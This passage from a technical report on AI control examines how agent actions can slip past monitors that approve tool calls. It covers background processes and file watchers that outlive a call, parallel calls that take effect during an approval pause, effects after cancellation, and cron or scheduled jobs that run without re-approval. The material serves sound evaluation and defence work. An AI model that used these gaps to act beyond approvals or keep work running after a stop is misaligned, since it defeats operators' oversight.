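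| Condition | One-shot code task | Multi-step shell task |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | By construction | By construction if a shell is the only tool; otherwise depends on the environment |
| Order | By construction | By construction for calls that the harness holds |
| Fidelity: what runs | By construction for the program's text; libraries depend on the environment | By construction for the command's text; the files it uses depend on the environment |
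| Fidelity: the state | Depends on the environment (fixed image, clean start) | Depends on the environment (no leftover processes, no other writers) |
| Fidelity: the count | Depends on the environment (retries) | Depends on the environment (retries) |
| Fidelity: later use of approved code | Not tested | Not tested |
| Finality after a rejection | By construction | By construction for the rejected command; earlier commands may still be working |
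| Finality after a stop | Not tested, since nothing runs during the review | Depends on the environment; not tested unless someone stops a command midway |

### Questions for a methods section

These questions help a reader tell which entries in the table apply to a given experiment:

1. Does the harness wait for the verdict, or does the monitor score the transcript afterwards?
2. Which tools can the model use, and which of them go to the monitor whose catch rate the study reports? Do any run on the provider's servers?
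3. Does the monitor receive only the command, or also the history and the contents of the scripts that the command runs?
4. Does each command get a new shell, or does one session stay open?
5. Can several calls run at once, and can anything else change the same files?
6. When time runs out, which processes does the harness kill, and does it ever retry a command?
7. Does anything keep running between the last command and the grading?
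8. Which effects could reach a commit point during the run?
9. Did the experimenters ever reject or stop work midway and then look for further effects?
10. If the product is code, does the study make any claim about what happens when other people run it?

Suppose a methods section states that "a monitor approves each bash command before it runs in a Docker container". That answers the first question and part of the second. It leaves open whether the agent had a file editor that bypassed the monitor, whether the monitor could read the scripts, and whether the container had internet access. If the researchers have published their code, the tool list, approval policy and container configuration will settle these points faster than the paper. The sixth and seventh questions are harder to answer from configuration files. The simplest test is to run a harmless command that writes the time to a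 file every second, let it run past its time limit, and check whether the file keeps growing.

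## Background processes and parallel calls

In a multi-step shell task, the harness treats a command as finished when its tool call returns. But many everyday commands start a process and return without waiting for it to finish.

### How work outlives its call

A shell normally waits for a program to exit before it runs the next command. An ampersand at the end of the line makes the shell continue immediately instead. A program can also start a helper process, detach it and then exit. The call can then return while the helper keeps running, because a Linux process doesn't end when its parent does; the operating system assigns it a new parent.

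Developers routinely rely on processes that must keep running after the command that started them returns. Cloudflare's guide to its sandbox for running code, *Run background processes*, recommends such processes for web servers, databases, log watchers and development servers that reload when the code changes. A file watcher waits for a source file to change and then runs a command, such as a rebuild. Many test runners can similarly rerun the tests after every edit.

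Some platforms give agents a separate tool for long-running jobs. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes one that returns a job ID immediately and lets the job run while the agent does other things. When the agent's session ends, the tool terminates any jobs still running. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, lets a background command continue after the program that started it disconnects. The command runs until it finishes or reaches its time limit, and a different program can reconnect later to collect the result. The software that obtained the monitor's approval may therefore have disconnected before the command takes effect.

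A dedicated tool at least shows the monitor that the command is meant to keep running, which is often unclear from the shell text alone. For example, `make docs-live` could run for ten seconds or a week, depending on the build script.

A command may also end up in the background without anyone choosing to put it there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out thirty design decisions for harnesses, each with a testable rule. When a command exceeds its time limit, the rule allows the harness either to kill it and report this, or to move it to the background and track it until it ends. Killing the command loses its work, while tracking it requires the harness to keep a list of what is running. In one mode, Joshi's own harness did neither. It reported a command with a three-second limit as timed out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the agent's turn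 for 45 seconds. This was one developer's test of his own software, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

### The documentation build with a file watcher

Suppose the agent from the documentation example has to rewrite the installation guide. To preview its changes as web pages, it proposes `make docs-live`. This command builds the site once and leaves a file watcher running, which rebuilds and publishes the site whenever a source page changes. The monitor reads the command, the build script and the current pages.

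| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:04 | The monitor approves `make docs-live` |
| 10:30:21 | The first build publishes the site |
| 10:30:22 | The tool call returns, and the watcher keeps running |
| 10:41:12 | The monitor approves an edit that rewrites half of the installation guide |
| 10:41:13 | The harness saves the edit, and the watcher starts a build |
| 10:41:30 | The build publishes the half-finished guide |
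| 10:41:42 | The harness saves a second approved edit, and the watcher starts another build |
| 10:41:50 | The operator sees the half-finished guide online and presses stop |
| 10:41:51 | The harness ends the agent loop and reports that the work has stopped |
| 10:41:59 | The watcher's build publishes the second edit |

Coverage holds, because every published page traces back to commands and edits that the monitor received. Order also holds, because the half-finished guide went live at 10:41:30, after the monitor had approved both the watcher and the edit. A check that compares the times of decisions and effects would therefore pass.

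Fidelity fails because the monitor approved the watcher based on the pages as they were at 10:30, when the guide that went live at 10:41:30 didn't exist. If the approval was for one build, the count is also wrong, since there were three. A monitor that had read the build script carefully might have approved an unlimited series of builds, which would make the count correct, but it still couldn't have judged pages that hadn't been written yet.

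The stop was not final, because the work published another page at 10:41:59, after the harness had reported it stopped. The harness had ended its own loop but left the watcher running.

The approval of the edit at 10:41:12 is perhaps the most instructive event in the table. Saving a half-finished page in the project folder publishes it if the watcher is running. Otherwise the save is harmless, because the agent can change the page back before anyone else sees it. The text of the tool call is the same in both cases, so a monitor can judge the edit correctly only if it knows which processes are running. The team could avoid the problem by having the watcher build into a private folder.

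### An approval that pauses only one branch

When several calls run at once, rejecting one may also not prevent the effects of another. A model can put more than one tool call into a single response, and many frameworks let developers run workflow branches in parallel. Suppose the agent proposes, in one response, to publish the finished guide and to email customers a link to it. The company requires approval for publishing. The email goes out while the reviewer is reading the guide. The reviewer then rejects the guide, and customers are left with a link to a page that doesn't exist.

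Khan tested whether six agent frameworks allow this: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show a failure, using ordinary functions in place of a language model so that the result depended only on the framework. Before each run, Khan defined what would count as a violation, such as an action taking effect while the run is waiting for approval. Every test therefore had a yes-or-no result, which was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

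Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action runs. In all five, a parallel action took effect while the approval was pending, and a later rejection couldn't undo it. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause to test.

To find out which actions escape, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in the Python version of LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, with one approval gate and one to three actions that had effects. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds. It starts all the steps that are ready and waits for them to finish before starting the next round.

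| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

The pause prevents LangGraph from starting another round but doesn't interrupt the current one, so a developer can predict from a workflow's layout which actions will run before review. A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a decision. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, with twenty runs at each length, and the action took effect every time. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

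Which condition fails in the email example depends on what the company required. If the email needed its own approval, order fails, because the email went out before the decision. If the company's rules covered the email but nobody had connected the email tool to the monitor, coverage fails. The monitor might also have approved the email separately, assuming that the guide would be online when the email arrived. Both calls would then have had a verdict in time, but fidelity would fail, because the email went out in a different state from the one the monitor had judged.

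Khan argues that a framework has only three options if its parallel branches can take effect independently and an approval request pauses only its own branch. It can make the other branches wait, let their effects through, or check every effect at a separate point that the workflow's schedule can't override. None of the frameworks Khan measured makes the other branches wait. A harness that executes one command at a time does, but it runs more slowly. A harness that discards the rest of a response when the monitor rejects any call in it also does, provided it waits for every verdict before running anything.

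Resuming after an approval can cause a different error. Both versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from the beginning, so they repeat any action the step took before asking for approval. In Khan's test, one approved run produced two effects, which violates fidelity because the counts don't match. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK record completed work and didn't repeat it.

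### Effects after a cancellation or a timeout

Whether a framework can cancel a tool depends on how the tool runs. A blocking tool occupies a thread, a separate line of execution within the process, until it finishes. Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside, so the framework stops waiting and reports the tool as cancelled while it keeps running. An asynchronous Python tool hands back control whenever it waits for something, such as a server's reply, and the framework can cancel it then.

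Khan found that in all five Python frameworks, a blocking tool took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even an asynchronous tool finished its work, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, the object that represents a pending result. Two tools that do the same job can therefore behave differently after a stop, and the tool call doesn't show which kind of tool it is using.

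Timeout results varied more. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework, the effect still occurred after the reported timeout. Neither Microsoft's framework nor the Python version of LangGraph had a built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test. The OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly and did not allow developers to set its time limit on blocking tools. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only once the work was complete. It formally passed because no effect followed the report, but the time limit did not prevent the action.

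| Framework | Parallel action during the pause | Repeat on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Blocking tools only | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes (blocking tool tested) | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Blocking tools only | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Blocking tools only | No; refuses the setting for blocking tools |
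| CrewAI | No such gate | Not tested | Yes | No, but reports late |

The entries marked "No" show that ordinary designs can behave soundly on each of these points except the parallel action, where every framework with a gate failed. Khan ranks this fault as the most serious because it defeats the purpose of an approval, whereas a late effect after a cancellation or timeout is limited to the one action under way.

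That limit doesn't apply to background processes. Khan's tools were functions inside the framework's own process, and each had a single effect. The file watcher is a separate process that can keep publishing as long as it runs, so a framework could cancel every function and still leave the watcher running.

Docker avoids the pause for approval in background agents, which work on a delegated task while the main agent continues. According to Docker, the software automatically denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user for approval, unless someone has approved the tool in advance. This removes the risk that other actions run while a call awaits approval, but the agent may fail at tasks that a person would have approved.

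### How often models make such calls

A parallel action can escape only if the workflow contains one or the model proposes one. To estimate how often models propose them, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. Khan counted the runs in which the model requested the action in the same response as a lookup.

Three of the five models almost never did so when Khan reached them through an intermediary service. Their low rates couldn't be a response to risk, because they didn't request lookups together even after Khan removed the consequential action from one task. In that version, GPT-4o requested the two remaining lookups together in 12 of 15 trials, while the three models didn't do so in any of 90. The service may have been responsible. Khan repeated the measurement over more direct connections, in two cases with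 a newer model from the same family, and the table uses those results for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek.

Khan then connected the models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on three tasks that had produced the pattern. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action took effect while the approval was pending.

| Model | Requested the action together with a lookup (ten tasks) | Action took effect during the pause (three tasks) |
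|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The percentages are shares of the runs in which the model called the consequential tool. The figure for Llama also leaves out 117 runs in which it invented tools. Rates varied a lot between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of one clean-up task, and Claude did so in 34 of 100 runs of a transfer task.

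In all 215 cases where a model combined the calls, the action took effect during the pause. Khan presents this as confirmation of the mechanism, but it adds less evidence than it seems to. Khan's workflow always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one, and the 1,000 random workflows had already shown that LangGraph always lets such an action through. In the models' own responses, the calls issued alongside the consequential action were lookups. If a deployment made the consequential tool itself wait for approval, only the lookups would run during the pause, which is usually harmless. The 215 runs are best read as a count of how often models issued parallel calls in tasks that encouraged them.

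The rate appears to be lower on tasks that Khan didn't write. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. About one turn in seven contained parallel calls, nearly all of them lookups. None of the 71 responses that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. On these more natural tasks, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time.

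GPT-4o was a partial exception. In 9 of its 52 responses with a consequential action, it requested two or more changes at once, which Claude never did. This pattern is more dangerous because approving or rejecting one change doesn't hold back the other. When Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each consisted of two independent changes, such as deploying a release and notifying the team, it issued both changes together in all 500 runs. Tasks that need multiple changes aren't rare in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential changes.

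The evidence suggests that the structure of the task matters more than any general caution in the model, but all 500 runs used a single model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models may combine calls more or less often. Khan's figures also don't estimate how often unapproved actions take effect in real deployments.

### Whether anyone promised a full stop

Khan's study is a single-author preprint, and Khan also designed SoundGate, the gate it proposes as a repair. Its two kinds of findings deserve different degrees of trust. The framework tests are small and deterministic and need no model, so another researcher could check them in an afternoon, but they describe particular releases that developers may since have changed. The frequency figures depend on Khan's choice of tasks and models.

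User reports offer some independent support. Khan found 13 public reports of such failures in the issue trackers of three projects. Six concern repeated work after a resume, and two concern cancellations. The other five describe errors in handling several parallel approval requests, but no user reported that an action had taken effect while an approval was pending. Operators may not have noticed this, or it may seldom happen.

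Khan calls the rule that a pause or stop halts everything an implied contract with a framework's users, based on the controls' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which does suggest more than one branch. But it also states that a step restarts from its beginning after a pause, so a developer who had read it would expect the repetition. Other controls are narrower by design. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, a study of how to contain faults among several agents, note that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancels individual tasks. An operator who cancels one task has no reason to expect the others to stop.

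Temporal makes the point clearly. It is a durable-execution engine, which means that it records each completed unit of work so that a long-running workflow can survive a crash and continue. Developers often recommend such engines as the remedy for unreliable agent workflows, so Khan ran the same kinds of tests on one:

- After a forced restart, Temporal used the recorded result of the completed action and didn't perform it again.
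- While a workflow was waiting for approval, a parallel action took effect, as it had in the agent frameworks.
- After a cancellation, a blocking action still took effect unless it regularly reported back to Temporal, which is how it learns that someone has cancelled it.
- After a timeout, an action that had overrun its deadline still took effect.

Temporal's documentation says that cancellation needs the cooperation of the running work, and it never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises. But control experimenters who claim that nothing happens before the monitor's verdict or after a stop need a system that behaves that way, whatever its documentation says. Running commands strictly one at a time avoids the problem with parallel calls, but a blocking tool or a background process can still cause late effects.

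### What an evaluator should record

An ordinary transcript contains the proposed calls, the verdicts and the outputs. To find work that outlived its call, an evaluator also needs the process tree, which shows which process started which. Snapshots before and after each call would reveal the file watcher but could miss a helper that starts and ends between them, so it is better to have the kernel log every process as it starts and exits. The log should begin before the agent does, because a detached process gets a new parent, which makes its origin hard to reconstruct. Linux can also place each call's processes in a separate control group, which ordinary child processes stay in even after they detach.

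Each process should then be matched to the call that started it, which can be difficult. Joshi describes harnesses that start simple read-only calls before the model has finished its response. If the connection drops and the harness requests a new response, a command from the abandoned response may keep running under an ID that the model never received. A record built only from the final transcript would omit that command.

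For completion times, let *r(e)* be the time at which the tool call behind an effect *e* returned, and *c(e)*, as before, its commit time. The loop in a multi-step shell task relies on

*c(e)* ≤ *r(e)* for every effect *e*.

The two documentation builds show why this check is needed in addition to the one for order:

| Command | Decision | Call returned | Last process exited | Last effect committed |
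|---|---|---|---|---|
| `make docs` | 10:00:04 | 10:00:23 | 10:00:22 | 10:00:21 |
| `make docs-live` | 10:30:04 | 10:30:22 | Still running | 10:41:59 |

In both rows the decision comes before the last effect, but only `make docs` had finished when its call returned. An evaluator who records only decisions and returns would see two approved commands that took about twenty seconds each.

Tests of finality need rejected and interrupted runs, and should also include timeouts, both blocking and asynchronous tools, and at least one pair of parallel calls. The important times for each stop are when the operator pressed stop, when the harness reported that the work had stopped, and when the last effect occurred. The first two can be seconds apart. Zhan and colleagues found that one in a hundred control commands to the busiest site in a system spread over several machines took about 2.3 seconds or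 longer.

A stop has to reach whatever will produce the next action, not just the queue of pending calls. In a set of test workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 unwanted actions that were still preventable when an alarm went off. The agents had already issued only one of them, and the other 75 were going to come from work that hadn't run yet.

The evaluator must also decide in advance what a stop should end. Under Joshi's rule, stopping a turn should kill that turn's processes but spare background work from earlier turns, which suits a developer who wants to keep a server running. In the documentation example, this rule would spare the watcher if the agent had started it a turn earlier. Joshi's harness started no new tools after a stop in his tests, but it failed his broader checklist item on stopping.

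Finally, the environment has to keep running long enough for late effects to appear, and a log with no new entries doesn't prove that there will be none. A file watcher, for example, does nothing until a file changes, so after the stop the evaluator should edit one of the source pages and check whether the website changes.

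## Scheduled jobs and other delayed execution

The file watcher was running when the operator pressed stop, so a harness that tracked its processes could have ended it. A scheduled job leaves no process to end, because the agent's command only adds an instruction to a schedule and finishes within a second. Another program starts the work hours later.

### Who starts the work

On Linux, that program has traditionally been cron. Each user can keep a table of commands and times, called a crontab. According to the manual page, Vixie's *crontab(5)* (2012), cron checks the tables every minute and runs any command that is due, using the account of the table's owner. By default, it mails the output to the owner. It doesn't contact the harness that added the entry, which may have shut down by then.

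systemd, which manages services on most Linux distributions, keeps the timetable separate from the work. A timer file sets the time, and a matching service file defines the program and the account it uses. The manual page *systemd.timer(5)* describes an option for catching up on missed runs. With this option, a job approved for 23:00 on a computer that was off overnight may run at 08:40, when someone switches it on.

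Software teams also schedule work on the services that host their code. On GitHub, a workflow is a list of automated steps, such as building and testing a project. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that a scheduled workflow runs on the latest commit (saved version) of the project's default branch. GitHub associates each run with a user account, called the actor. Removing that user from the organisation doesn't stop the runs, because GitHub checks whether the account itself is active.

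Some delayed work waits for an event instead of a time. A message queue holds requests until another program collects them, and that program usually acts under its own account. A database trigger is a stored instruction that the database runs when someone changes a table, for example to record a shipping request for each new order. The trigger runs with the rights of either the account that made the change or the account that defined the trigger, depending on the product and its settings.

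Agent products now also offer schedules, which start a whole agent session that chooses its own actions. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a session that starts at 2 a.m. every day, takes the top bug from an issue tracker, attempts a fix and opens a draft of the change for review. Each cloud run begins with a fresh copy of the code and a saved prompt. It acts through the connected accounts of the person who set it up, so its Slack messages appear to come from that person.

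Anthropic tells the model to carry out the saved prompt but doesn't count it as consent to any action during the run. The prompt is evidence only that an authorised session stored it earlier. In auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks actions during the run, and some actions make the run wait for a person. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic described these runs as having no approval prompts, so a study that uses the feature should record the dates of its runs.

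OpenAI's *Automations* describes a different default for Codex, in which scheduled runs keep the user's sandbox settings but proceed without approval unless the organisation's administrators forbid this. Users can ask Codex to create an automation during an ordinary conversation, so a single request in a monitored session can set up a long series of runs that nobody has to approve.

| Mechanism | What starts the work | Identity | Is the monitor called again? |
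|---|---|---|---|
| cron | The cron service | The crontab's owner | Only if the command calls it |
| systemd timer | The service manager | The account set for the service | Only if the service calls it |
| GitHub schedule | GitHub | The workflow's credentials, with a user as actor | Only if the workflow calls it |
| Message queue | The program that collects the message | Usually that program's account | Only if that program calls it |
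| Database trigger | The database | The account that changed the data or defined the trigger | Only if the trigger calls it |
| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic's service | The creator's connected accounts | In auto mode, a classifier checks actions in each run |
| Codex automation | The Codex app | The app's user, within the sandbox | No approval requests by default |

A monitor that approves a job to run "once a night" can't determine from the schedule alone exactly how many times the job will run, because that also depends on the scheduler. When the clocks go forward, cron skips a job set for a time that doesn't exist that night, and when they go back, it runs a job twice if its time occurs twice. If a computer sleeps through several runs, systemd starts the job only once when the computer wakes. GitHub may delay or drop a run when its service is busy.

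### The nightly publishing job

Suppose the documentation team wants its site rebuilt every night. On Monday afternoon, the agent proposes adding this line to the team's crontab:

`0 23 * * * cd /srv/docs && make docs`

The line runs the familiar build at 23:00 every day. The monitor reads it along with the build script and the current source pages, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Two days later, a colleague who doesn't know about the nightly job saves a draft of next year's prices in the source folder.

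| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:00 | The monitor approves the crontab line, and the call returns |
| Monday and Tuesday 23:00 | The job publishes the pages that the monitor read |
| Wednesday 11:00 | The colleague saves the draft price list |
| Wednesday to Sunday 23:00 | The job publishes the site with the draft prices, once each night |

One decision has covered seven executions, five of them on content the monitor never saw.

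Coverage holds because all seven publications trace back to the line the agent submitted. Order holds too, because the decision came eight hours before the first run and more than six days before the last. A longer gap gives the source pages more time to change, though it looks safer if one checks only that the decision came first.

Fidelity fails for the five runs from Wednesday onwards. The monitor judged the same command, but in a state that no longer exists. As with the file watcher, the count is also wrong if the monitor approved the command as a single build, because it runs six times.

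Finality matters only when someone tries to stop the work. Suppose the operator sees the prices online at 09:00 on Thursday and ends the agent's session, expecting this to stop everything the agent set up. The harness kills every process the session started, but the crontab line stays and the job publishes the prices on four more nights. The process records recommended for background work wouldn't connect these builds to the agent, because cron started them. An evaluator has to compare the crontabs, timers, workflow files and product schedules from before and after the agent's run.

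A typical experiment would miss this problem. It might end after half an hour, and many containers don't run cron, so the 23:00 job would never start. To test for the problem, an evaluator can install cron, schedule a harmless build to run every minute, and change its input after the second run. Seven minutes of runs then simulate a week of nightly ones.

### Approvals that go stale

The price list made the approval out of date without anyone withdrawing it. Zhou and Zhang discuss a similar case in which an assistant prepares a report, has it reviewed and queues it for a named recipient. While the message is waiting, the contact may change or the reviewer may withdraw the approval. Either change can make the queued message unauthorised, even though nothing was wrong when the assistant prepared it.

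Sending the report violates the fidelity condition if the recipient has moved to another company, because the approval rested on a fact that is no longer true. It violates the finality condition if the reviewer has withdrawn the approval. A check for withdrawn approvals would miss the first case, because no one has withdrawn the approval.

How much a withdrawal can achieve depends on how far the operation has got. The table applies Zhou and Zhang's analysis to the report:

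| Stage at the time of withdrawal | What withdrawal can still prevent |
|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't read the records | The reading |
| The assistant has copied the records | Further reading; other controls must restrict the copies |
| The message is in the assistant's own queue | The sending, if the sender checks the approval again |
| The mail service has accepted the message | Nothing, unless the service can cancel it |
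| The request timed out and its outcome is unknown | A retry, though the original may have gone through |
| The recipient has the report | Nothing |

When software doesn't know whether an action succeeded, assuming either success or failure can be wrong. Suppose an agent is allowed to buy only one item and its order times out. If the software assumes the order failed, the agent may buy a second item, and if it assumes the order succeeded, the agent may never buy the one it needs. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the order and counting the item as possibly bought until the shop reports what happened.

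A fixed key for each order, like those in Khan's gate, prevents a duplicate only if the agent repeats the order exactly. After a timeout, the agent might instead split the purchase or switch to another tool, and the key would no longer match. Unlike an extra purchase, which can be refunded, the disclosure of a confidential report can't be undone.

In the publishing example, an operator who acts on Thursday morning is too late to stop Wednesday's publication, which readers may already have seen. Thursday's build is still easy to prevent because it hasn't read anything yet. But cron keeps no record of approvals, so withdrawing one has no effect until someone deletes the job's crontab line or the job checks whether its approval still stands.

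### Reviewed code that other systems run later

The same gap exists between reviewing code and running it, as with the function that deleted customer records. Teams usually review changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a shared branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the difference between the old and new code when a reviewer approves a pull request. Teams can turn on an option that cancels the approval if that difference later changes.

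GitHub tightened this in 2023. According to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the option now also cancels an approval when the merge base (the older version from which GitHub calculates the difference) changes. An approval counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. If someone merges the code on their own computer, a protected branch rejects the result unless it matches the merge GitHub would have made.

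These rules protect the approval until the merge but don't govern what happens when the code runs. Suppose one reviewer approves a new build script on Monday and another approves a change to the page templates on Wednesday. A workflow scheduled for Wednesday night uses the latest commit, so it runs the new script with the new templates. Both changes were reviewed, but possibly nobody considered how they would work together.

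The later run may also have more access than the reviewer expected. GitHub can start one workflow when another finishes, and the new workflow can use secrets and write permissions that the earlier one lacked. This lets a team test code without giving the tests permission to publish. But the second workflow starts even if the first failed, unless its developer adds a condition. A team that forgets the condition could publish documentation from a build that failed its tests.

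Merged text can affect later agents too. A cloud task in Claude Code normally starts from the default branch and can use the skills (reusable instructions for the agent) stored there. Someone who approves a small edit to a skill is also approving a change in how future sessions behave, and those sessions may have access to the team's Slack account. To test this behaviour, experimenters would have to merge the change and run the scheduled task.

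### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a careful review when someone creates the schedule. The monitor should receive the command, the scripts and inputs it uses, the account it runs under, how often it runs and when the schedule ends. The monitor also has to detect that a call creates a schedule, which may not be clear from the tool's name. Zhou and Zhang propose descriptions of each tool's effects, which could include actions the tool schedules for later. Developers would have to update these descriptions whenever a tool changes.

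OpenAI advises users to test an automation's prompt by hand and review the first few results. That would catch a badly written job, but in the publishing example, someone who checked the first two nights would have found nothing wrong, because the price list arrived on the third day.

Checking again at every run catches the price list. The best time for the check is between the build and publication, while the finished pages are still in the private folder. An automatic monitor can easily do this at 23:00. If a person has to decide, the site may stay out of date until morning, and the reviewer must make seven more decisions each week, most of them about pages that haven't changed.

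Binding the approval to exact content avoids most of those decisions. The team stores the approval with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the build script and all the source pages. Each night the job recalculates the hash and publishes only if it matches the stored one. Monday's approval covers two runs, and Wednesday's run needs a new decision. The job must calculate the hash and build the site from the same saved copy, or someone could edit a page between the two steps.

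The drawback is that a corrected spelling mistake stops the job just as the price list does. The hash also has to include everything that affects the result. If the build fetches exchange rates from the internet, the team can't hash them on Monday. For a site that changes every day, this remedy amounts to a check at every run.

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken or outdated approval can last. It doesn't detect changes, so its protection depends partly on when they happen. If approvals expire after 48 hours, the monitor has to review the job again at 15:00 on Wednesday, in time to find the price list. If the colleague had saved the page at 16:00, the job would have published it on Wednesday and Thursday before the next review. Expiry can also stop work that people rely on, such as a nightly backup.

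Existing products have automatic shut-offs, but these aren't designed to catch outdated jobs. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity, and Anthropic turns off a cloud task after 72 hours without a working GitHub connection. An outdated job can therefore keep running indefinitely if the project is active and the connection works.

The table compares the remedies for the week in the example. The check at every run is in addition to Monday's review. The last row is based on the owner looking at the site each morning and removing the job on Thursday.

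| Remedy | Decisions by the monitor | Publications it hadn't judged |
|---|---|---|
| Review at creation only | 1 | 5 |
| Check at every run | 8 | 0 |
| Approval bound to content | 2 | 0 |
| Approval expires after 48 hours | 4 | 0, or 2 with the later edit |
| Review at creation and an attentive owner | 1 | 1 |

For this job, tying the approval to the content gives the best result with the fewest decisions. For a backup that copies constantly changing files to the same private disk, a good initial review and an owner work better, because where the copies go matters more than what they contain.

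Every job needs an owner to renew approvals, answer questions and remove the job when it is no longer useful. The account that a scheduler records may not belong to a suitable owner. cron mails a job's output to the crontab's owner, but if the agent has its own account, that mail may go unread. GitHub notifies whoever last edited the schedule, who may have corrected only the time. A cloud task in Claude Code belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with colleagues. Teams therefore need their own list of jobs, with a named person for each and a rule for handing jobs over when someone leaves. Keeping that list up to date takes regular work, which is easy to neglect while the jobs run without trouble.

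## State shared between agents and processes

The nightly job went wrong because a colleague changed a file two days after the monitor approved the job. When several agents work on the same project, one agent can cause the same problem by changing a file just a second after the monitor approves another agent's action.

Shared state is anything that one agent or process can change and another relies on. It includes files, databases, cached results, credentials that several agents use, spending limits and message channels. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies state by who can change it. An agent's mailbox is shared, since other agents can put messages there, but they can't directly edit its context window, which is therefore local.

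Once an agent has read a file, the text stays unchanged in its context. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that the agent will treat this text as current until it rereads the file or the software sends it an update. Yang and colleagues add that a tool call often takes milliseconds, while the model may spend seconds or minutes reasoning before it. Other agents can change a lot in that time.

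### A template that changes after the approval

Suppose two agents maintain the documentation site, each with its own harness and monitor. The first agent is trying to publish some corrected pages with `make docs`. The second is moving the notice that tells readers which software version a page describes. The notice is in a template that the build wraps around every page. Moving it takes two edits, one to remove it and one to reinsert it in a new position.

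| Time | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:02 | The monitor reads the build script, the pages and the template | |
| 14:00:04 | The monitor approves one run of `make docs` | |
| 14:00:05 | | The harness saves an approved edit that removes the notice |
| 14:00:06 | The build starts and reads the template | |
| 14:00:21 | The build publishes every page without the notice | |
| 14:00:40 | | The harness saves an approved edit that puts the notice back |

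Readers won't see version notices until someone runs the build again. Neither monitor made an obvious mistake. The first approved a build whose pages and template were sound, and the second approved an edit to a working file that readers wouldn't see until someone published it.

Coverage and order hold, and the build ran once, as approved. Fidelity fails because the build used a template that the first monitor hadn't read. The earlier checks for late effects would miss this fault, since the build finished before its call returned, left no process running and scheduled nothing. To find it, an evaluator has to record the version of each input both when the monitor reads it and when the build does.

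Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate web pages. An agent chooses an action *a* after observing the state *s₁*, and the action takes place in a later state *s₂*. Bind(*a*, *s*) is whatever the action refers to in state *s*. The problem occurs if

*s₁* ≠ *s₂* and Bind(*a*, *s₁*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s₂*).

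The second part matters because state changes constantly, and some changes, such as a new line in an unrelated log file, are harmless. In the example, `make docs` refers to a template with the notice at 14:00:02 and to one without it at 14:00:06.

Jiang and colleagues measure the gap from the agent's own observation. A control experiment adds a later check by the monitor, which may notice that the agent's information is out of date if it looks at the current files. A monitor that receives only the agent's history has the same outdated information as the agent. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads a helper file and starts to write code that calls its function `f_A`, while another agent renames the function to `func_A`. The first agent's code looks right to anyone who has only that agent's transcript, but it will fail when it runs.

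In many ordinary tasks, something an agent reads in one step could change before a later step relies on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, checked 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing benchmark by hand and found that this was possible in 56. How often such a change happens depends on who else is working at the same time.

Lilienthal and Hong also combined pairs of tools so that the check and the action ran as one operation. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average time between the two from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But combined tools make control harder because a monitor can't intervene between the check and the action. It has to approve both before the check's result is available.

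### Agents that never touch the same object

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs services in containers. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one affected service for the next release, using the image the service was running.

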